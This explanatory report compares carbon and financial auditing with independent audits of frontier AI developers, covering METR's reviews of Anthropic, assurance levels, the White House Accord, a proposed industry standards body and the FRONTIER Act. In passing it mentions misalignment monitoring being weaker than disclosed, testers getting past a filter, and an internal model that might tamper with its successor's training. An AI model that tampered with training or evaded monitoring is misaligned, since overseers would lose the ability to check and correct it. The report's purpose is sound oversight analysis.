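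Two international standards govern this work. ISO 14064-3, first published in 2006, covers how verifiers plan and carry out checks on greenhouse gas statements. It distinguishes verifying past emissions from validating the assumptions behind a forecast, and validation is closer to what the auditor of an AI risk report would have to do. ISSA 5000, issued by the board that writes the auditing standards most countries use, covers all sustainability information and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Both standards allow limited and reasonable assurance, and neither fixes the materiality level at 5%. The verifier or the programme that collects the reports sets that level. The EU's emissions trading scheme, for instance, uses 5% for most plants and 2% for the largest.

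### Does assurance improve the data?

There is less evidence than one might expect that audits improve reports. Downar and colleagues trusted the plant data from the EU's emissions trading scheme partly because verifiers had checked it. But the scheme also has fines, officials and a price on every tonne emitted, so nobody can say how much of the data's quality is due to the verifiers.

*Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality* (Ballou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with assured voluntary sustainability reports were more likely to restate earlier figures. That suggests the checkers were finding mistakes, although companies that pay for assurance may also be more careful to begin with. But in 2022 China's environment ministry accused four consulting and testing firms of falsifying or mishandling data for the national carbon market.

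Even a perfect audit confirms only that a report follows its criteria. The bakery that bought solar certificates could get reasonable assurance for its Scope 2 figure of zero, and the two owners of a power plant who both reported zero under Scope 1 could get it for their figures too.

### What replaces the 5%

A percentage threshold works for carbon because the error and the total are both in tonnes. If an auditor repeats the test behind Tern's 97 refusals out of 100 and gets 93, Tern has overstated its refusals by about 4%, which would pass. But the model answered 7 dangerous requests instead of 3, so Tern has also understated its failures by more than half. The auditor would also have to rule out chance, because a model that refuses 95% of such requests on average will refuse 97 or more out of 100 about a quarter of the time, and 93 or fewer about as often.

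A better test would be whether correcting the error would change a conclusion. An error would be material if the correct figure would move a model across a capability threshold or require the developer to add a safeguard. Leaving out a whole model, as Tern might do with its internal one, would always be material.

Even one answer to a survey can matter by that test. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue, and also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's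 release.

An AI auditor has to say whether it is endorsing a report's conclusion or the evidence for it. A carbon verifier rarely has to make this distinction, because the total is the sum of the evidence. Vague thresholds make the AI auditor's task harder. If the threshold is "meaningful" help with a weapon, two honest auditors could disagree about whether an error crossed it.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

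Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. The Tern column in the table shows whether an audit at each level could rule out an undisclosed model at Tern.

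| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Could it rule out a hidden model at Tern? | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | some non-public information, mainly on one system | heavy | no | yes, the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | more non-public information, across the company | moderate | probably only a badly hidden one | a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | the full range of systems, processes and risks | low | most cases, but not a determined deception | no |
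| AAL-4 | deep enough to detect any material deception | minimal | yes | no |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need techniques that don't exist yet, so they ask funders to pay for research and the leading companies to host early trials.

Unlike limited and reasonable assurance, the AALs also indicate how far the auditor considered that the company might be lying. A carbon verifier normally accepts that a fuel bill is genuine unless something looks wrong, even when giving reasonable assurance. Considering deception may be excessive for an emissions report, but a developer hiding a dangerous model would have strong reasons to hide it well.

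Because models can change after an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically if a condition fails. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing components such as filters.

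### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 shows how much difference access makes. The two main pieces of work had very different terms:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | how much risk comes from misaligned models | how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report | internal training data, scores for unreleased models, forecasts, about 15 staff interviews |
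| Anthropic's rights | to veto the review or redact any of it | to redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | nothing | most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What the public could check | the reasoning, against the public risk report | the trend in scores for released models |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review relatively lightweight. Like Anthropic, they thought catastrophic risk was low as of July, but their best guess was that this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples left out of the public risk report,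 they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic cut nothing from the review, but public readers couldn't see all the evidence behind it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

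METR was able to publish one part of this evidence, an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider can therefore reproduce something like METR's answer, but only from the less informative part of the evidence. The redacted part included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down.

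The private data also showed how a true statement can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A carbon verifier with a 5% tolerance would have ignored the 1.5% gap, but here it determined whether the company described itself as below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

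METR's November access probably reached AAL-2 on this one question, but it was not an audit of the whole company. Anthropic could decline individual requests. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. To its credit, METR disclosed this. A financial auditor whose client withdrew part of the accounts would normally have to qualify its opinion or resign.

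### Who gets to see the evidence

Developers can't publish everything an auditor needs, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

Kolt and colleagues had suggested a version of this in 2024, in which developers would report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, with the amount of detail depending on who receives it. Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to audits. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse data that the auditors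 never see directly, though they would have to trust that system.

Tern's audit could have three versions. A regulator would get the full account of how testers got past the filter, Tern's board would get the same account with the auditor's recommendations, and the public would get the refusal figures and the auditor's conclusion. This only works if the public version describes what is missing. METR does this well. It kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

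In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks summaries are not enough. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Because companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, Cotra would have outside investigators concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. They could also tell good investigators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

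METR's own experience supports this. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Keeping a fuel bill confidential does little harm to a carbon audit, because any competent verifier would read it the same way. But when experts could interpret the evidence differently, redacting it also prevents readers from checking the auditor's judgement.

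According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

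### Who pays the auditor, and who checks them

Some of the best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had long chosen and paid the auditors who checked their air and water pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which, for some plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

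Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund. Assigning auditors at random would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few developers and qualified auditors, but an auditor would not lose its fee by publishing a bad result.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest when they sell consulting to the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, US law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. No such rule applies to evaluators of AI companies. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, yet it lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators, and Accenture also works with Anthropic to sell services built on its models. Readers should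 know about this relationship, though it doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a cooling-off period before people move between auditors and developers. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor.

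Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they evaluate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, and argues that rules written for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

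The objection about access is stronger. METR published criticism of Anthropic in May, October and November, which a captured evaluator would have been less likely to do. But METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Only a law or a contract that the developer can't cancel would remove that pressure.

Accreditation is the usual way to keep incompetent auditors out. The EU's emissions trading scheme accepts only accredited verifiers, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar programme for AI with several tiers and specialities. Draft US legislation also provides for accredited verifiers. But accreditation mostly tests whether a firm can do good work, and a capable firm can still approve misleading accounts, as Arthur Andersen did for Enron.

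Someone has to review an audit to find out whether it was any good. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for financial audits. Congress created it in 2002 in response to Enron and similar scandals. It inspects a selection of each firm's audits and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. It could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would have trouble finding inspectors at first, since most people with the right expertise work for developers or for the auditors it would inspect. The researchers suggest that, in the meantime, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good existing audits are.

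### The gap in the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet this commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks.

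*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar complaint and argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both critics have a commercial interest, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and A-LIGN sells audits of technology companies. Strict entry rules would suit established firms like these and could shut out small non-profits such as METR, which know far more about dangerous capabilities.

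The critics' complaint is still correct, because the Accord would let Tern choose a narrow scope and a friendly firm and count the result as independent oversight. Their interest is a better reason to be wary of their remedies than to reject the complaint. Desai's list includes minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, most of which Brundage and colleagues also want. The qualifications will be the hardest to settle. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators understand how models behave and that assurance firms understand controls and evidence, but that neither kind of expertise is enough by itself.

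AICPA, the US accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a joint package. Auditors examine a company's security controls in the established way, and technical testers try out its AI agents every quarter. The package is mainly for companies that sell AI agents to other businesses, so it wouldn't show whether Tern's internal model could tamper with its successor's training. But a frontier audit could pair the two professions in the same way.

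### Signs of an empty audit

Suppose Tern announces, "An independent firm has reviewed our safety practices and identified no significant concerns." A reader could find several problems with that sentence without seeing the audit.

- It names no criteria. The firm may have confirmed only that Tern has a safety framework.
- It doesn't list the models. The firm may never have heard of the stronger internal one.
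- It sounds like limited assurance, but it doesn't reveal how much testing the firm did or what it would have counted as significant.
- It has no date and no conditions. Tern may have changed its filters the following week.
- It is silent about who paid, what else the firm sells to Tern, and whether Tern could have stopped publication.
- It doesn't mention redactions, so nobody can tell whether the conclusion depends on evidence that Tern removed.

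Another bad sign is a reviewer that can't be independent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This review may catch mistakes, but it is part of the company's own work and doesn't count as an external audit.

A useful statement for Tern needn't be much longer than the empty one. It could read:

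> "Between 1 and 30 March we tested all three models that Tern disclosed to us and interviewed 12 of its staff. Tern's refusal figures were accurate to within two percentage points. We could not confirm that Tern has no other models. Tern redacted two items from this summary, and our conclusion on security depends on one of them. The regulator has both. A central fund paid our fee, we sell Tern nothing else, and Tern had no veto. Readers should not rely on these findings after 30 September, or after Tern changes its filters if that happens sooner."

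## Getting to a common standard through an industry body

No developer has to publish a statement as frank as the one suggested for Tern, and a company that did so alone could look worse than rivals that disclosed less. Developers could remove that disadvantage by agreeing on a standard among themselves. Six companies have promised the White House that they will meet to work on standards, and three of the six have been planning a new body to set them.

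### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

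- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

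The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
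| engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| announce a dated roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| put minimum internal standards in place for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| try to have independent directors meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. The company must announce its roadmap, but it could have its minimum standards "in place" without publishing them.

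The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

AI companies had made voluntary promises to the Biden administration three years earlier. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord is less definite, saying only that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

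### Six sets of minimum standards

If all six companies meet the January deadline, they will have six sets of minimum standards, which may be very different. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that Meta's framework requires safeguards only when a model has every capability that an attack would need, while OpenAI and Anthropic may act when it has some of them. Suppose an attack takes four capabilities and a new model has three. One developer could release the model without extra safeguards while another might add them first, and both could truthfully report that they had met their own minimum standards.

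Separate methods have turned into a common standard before, as with GAAP and the carbon standard for cement. In each case, someone compared the methods and chose among them. The December commitments don't require anyone to do this, and outsiders can't do it unless the companies publish their standards.

The standard would also depend on how the companies choose its rules. If they keep only what all of them already do, they will lose some of the most useful rules, such as drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, which several developers have not committed to. If they instead take the best practice on each point, the standard could be much stronger, as SaferAI's combined score suggested. But the companies with the weakest practices would have to change the most, and if the group works by consensus, any of them could block this approach.

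### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan based on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. Thomas (2026) proposed a FINRA for AI under federal supervision in April, and Google adopted the structure in its policy framework in June. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and said he wanted it running before the end of the year.

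The administration considered creating a similar watchdog, but Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the body would test, who would pay for it and what role the SEC would play. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that, by late September, the three companies were going ahead with their standards authority without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

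*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives the fullest account of what the Authority would do. It would support outside safety tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, a job that currently belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce.

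The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. The companies do not seem to have announced who would sit on the Authority's board, how its members would vote or what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, but most of the details come from anonymous sources. As of early December, there seems to be no launch announcement.

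### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by fees from its members. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the industry, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Brokers accept its authority largely because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading for the public.

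The government also supervises FINRA through the SEC, which reviews its rules and keeps authority over its most consequential decisions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls this "the public backstop". In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that much power unsupervised.

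| | FINRA | The Authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public | voluntary |
| Who reviews its rules | the SEC | no government agency |
| Penalties | fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | not set out |
| Appeals | to the SEC, then to the courts | not set out |

Suppose Tern joins the Authority, which then discovers that Tern has hidden its stronger internal model. The Authority could publish the finding or expel Tern. Tern could keep selling its released model either way, and if expelled, it would no longer have to answer the Authority's questions.

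Contracts could supply some of the missing enforcement power. Members could agree in advance to pay fines, to let the Authority publish bad results, and to fund audits they have no right to cancel. Such a contract would bind Tern once it had signed, but a developer with something to hide could choose not to join.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has done

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023, could have written a common standard. Its aims included best practices and standards from the start, according to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*. To join, companies must develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*.

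The Forum has done useful work on parts of the problem. It proposed the tiers for disclosing biological tests and hosts the agreement under which developers exchange information about threats. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes a fund the Forum set up for outside researchers to develop new tests of dangerous capabilities. But more than three years after the Forum's founding, its members still choose their own thresholds and most of their own tests.

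That record doesn't prove an industry standard is impossible. The Forum's members agreed to research and share good practice, which is much easier than agreeing to report in a way that might make one of them look worse than another. The Authority would have to get much the same companies to accept the harder commitment.

### The conditions that helped the GHG Protocol

Green's account of how the GHG Protocol succeeded suggests five conditions, few of which the industry route for AI meets so far.

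| Condition | GHG Protocol | Industry route for AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An NGO as equal partner | WRI wrote it with WBCSD | three companies are planning the Authority | no |
| Open drafting | over 300 contributors | a private working group | no |
| Road tests | companies tried the first draft | no public draft to try | not yet |
| A government that signals use | the EPA promised to use it in its own programme | the accord mentions possible laws, but the plan for federal oversight stalled | partly |
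| No strong rival | UNEP's tool was weak, and ISO came round | several laws, the EU code and other standards projects | no |

The lack of an NGO partner is probably the most serious gap. WRI's involvement made it hard for environmental groups to dismiss the GHG Protocol as an industry document. A respected chief executive would not give the Authority the same protection, because the companies could still outvote or replace that person. The partner would need half the votes and the right to leave publicly. It should also not sell or perform audits, since it would then be checking companies against rules it had helped them negotiate.

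The US government has not set an example of open drafting. In August it decided not to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Security may be a good reason to withhold particular test questions, but a reporting standard has to be public so that readers can check whether a report follows it.

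Road tests would be fairly easy to arrange. Two developers could each use the draft standard to report on the same openly available model, without seeing each other's work. If one reported a refusal rate of 95% and the other 70%, the drafters would know that the rules left developers too much choice.

Governments are sending AI developers mixed signals about regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. That gives developers little reason to prepare for a federal rule. They do face rules in the EU and three states, so they have the same motive to influence future regulation that drew companies into carbon accounting. But those rules also mean that the Authority would enter a field that governments had already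 begun to regulate.

The Authority would also have private competition. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI supports Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications. The two could divide the work, with Appia writing criteria for the whole supply chain and the Authority writing them for the most capable models. They could also produce incompatible reports, both backed by OpenAI.

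Meta is a bigger obstacle. According to Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord but had reportedly advised Trump against the standards body. With so few frontier developers, a standard without Meta would have a noticeable gap in coverage.

### The case for letting developers write it

The developers have most of the relevant knowledge. They know which tests have become too easy for their models, which tricks get past their filters and which figures they already collect. They can also pay for the work. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract excellent technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

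An industry body could also act quickly. If every leading model came close to full marks on a test, technical staff could replace it within weeks, while a legislature might need years. The Cato Institute likes the FINRA model partly because independent technical organisations could keep updating the standards and apply them only to the models that need them.

Speed is a better argument for having an industry body revise a standard than for having it write the first one. Rivals can spend a long time disagreeing, and WRI and WBCSD took about three years to write theirs under much less commercial pressure. Developers also don't need to control the standard to contribute their expertise. Their staff could draft the technical parts as individuals, as companies' employees did for the GHG Protocol, while people from outside the industry held enough votes to reject answers that were convenient for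 developers.

### Capture, cost and antitrust

A body that developers fund and run may come to protect them, a problem known as regulatory capture. This has happened in FINRA's own industry. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially wide. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police the dealers. The association was already under SEC supervision, which the Authority as planned would not have, and it still took outside researchers and federal investigators to expose the problem.

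Defenders of an industry body can reply that good governance reduces the danger. FINRA's board, for example, must now have more public members than industry ones. The Authority could copy that rule without a new law. It could also publish its members' votes, so outsiders could see whether the founders always rejected the measures that would cost them most.

Smaller developers worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere came last in SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks, so it has an interest here too, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

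Even well-meant rules could shut out small companies by making testing too expensive. If the required tests cost $10 million per model, testing one model would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of $100 million. Exempting small firms could leave dangerous models untested, since small firms can build them too. The Authority would do better to charge fees in proportion to revenue and use the money to run the same tests for everyone.

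Antitrust law limits what rivals can agree on, even when they call it a standard. In 1980 the largest American maker of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, helped pack a private fire-safety association's meeting with voters who rejected plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company was not immune from antitrust law. By contrast, the court protected the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit in 1975 because the SEC had the power to supervise them. The Authority would probably find it harder to claim such protection without a similar supervisor, and the White House's encouragement would not be a substitute for one.

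The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A common format for reporting test results does little to restrain competition and helps customers compare products. A joint rule on when members may release a model would be much riskier, because it could look like an agreement to restrict supply. The distinction matters because Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call. Developers who want a standard soon may want to keep it separate from any joint decision about slowing down. They could also ask the Justice Department to review their plan before they launch it.

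### Signs of success or failure

Outsiders won't have to wait years to judge this route, since each stage should produce something they can check.

| Stage | Encouraging sign | Discouraging sign |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 31 January 2027 | companies publish their minimum standards | companies announce that they have standards but don't release them |
| Launch of the Authority | outsiders hold at least half the votes, and Meta or a smaller developer joins | the three founders control the board |
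| First draft | the public can comment, and two teams get similar results for the same model | the first version anyone sees is final |
| First reports | at least one member has to publish a figure that embarrasses it | every member passes everything |
| First serious breach | the Authority names the company and imposes a penalty agreed in advance | the company resigns, or the matter stays private |
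| First outdated test | the Authority replaces it on schedule | members return to their own tests |

A missed launch date would be a weaker sign than most of these. The founders could launch on time by issuing a short code that describes what they already do. A body that took another year to bring in an NGO and test its draft would probably produce a better standard.

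## Getting to a common standard through legislation and regulators

Tern can decline to join an industry body, but it must report if a legislature requires it. The EU and California already require reports from frontier developers, and New York and Illinois soon will, though none of them specifies how to measure most of what a report contains. Their laws could still lead to a common standard. The states' rules could merge into a federal one, other governments could copy the EU's Code of Practice, or an international body could write a standard for all of these governments to cite.

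### When one law accepts another's report

A government can spare developers duplicate work by accepting compliance with someone else's rules as compliance with its own. California's SB 53 allows this in a limited way, for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules then meets its state reporting duty by following them, and breaks state law if it doesn't.

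The clause covers only incidents, not safety frameworks or model reports. It also doesn't let California accept a report written for the EU. The federal rules need not require that California get a copy of each report, so the state could stop hearing about incidents directly.

Pre-emption, in which a federal law stops states from regulating a subject at all, is blunter than having states accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own. Suppose Congress requires developers to report stolen model weights, and California later wants reports of near misses too. If California accepts the federal report for thefts, a developer reports a theft once, to the federal government, and a near miss to California. If Congress has pre-empted state rules on incidents, the developer doesn't have to report the near miss to anyone.

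Letting developers submit reports they wrote for other purposes saves them work but doesn't make the reports comparable. California's climate laws, which let companies reuse reports in this way, have the same effect.

### What California still has to settle

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI, passed while Congress was deadlocked. Other states have since moved in the same direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have the same core priorities as the three state laws and international approaches, and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. But California and New York both gave up stricter versions to reach their current texts, so the consensus doesn't yet extend to measurement.

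Much now depends on how California carries out its law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report identifies choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

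So far the law has relied more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California could improve comparability without a new law by publishing a detailed model form for incident reports, which New York and Illinois could copy. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the report's advice may well reach people who can act on it. Another writer has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

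### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill's July version by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Revenue and spending are totals over three years, and each group also has the duties of the groups listed above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
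|---|---|---|
| Frontier | trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | publish a model report, report serious incidents |
| Large | also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | also has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion | submit to continuing assessment by a verifier the government has licensed |

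The bill would fix several weaknesses in the state laws. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers would have to report stolen weights even if nobody got hurt. They would also have to report any loss of control over a model. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the term would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

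Comparability would still depend on how the official used these powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would allow, but not require, the official to prescribe common formats for reports. The official would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, so two developers with different verifiers could face different tests.

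The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand, since the expected loss is then $1 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 37, which raises the expected loss to $27 billion. The earlier example of a weapons attack showed that one set of uncertain assumptions can produce both figures, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

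The official could also raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could change the law to cover them.

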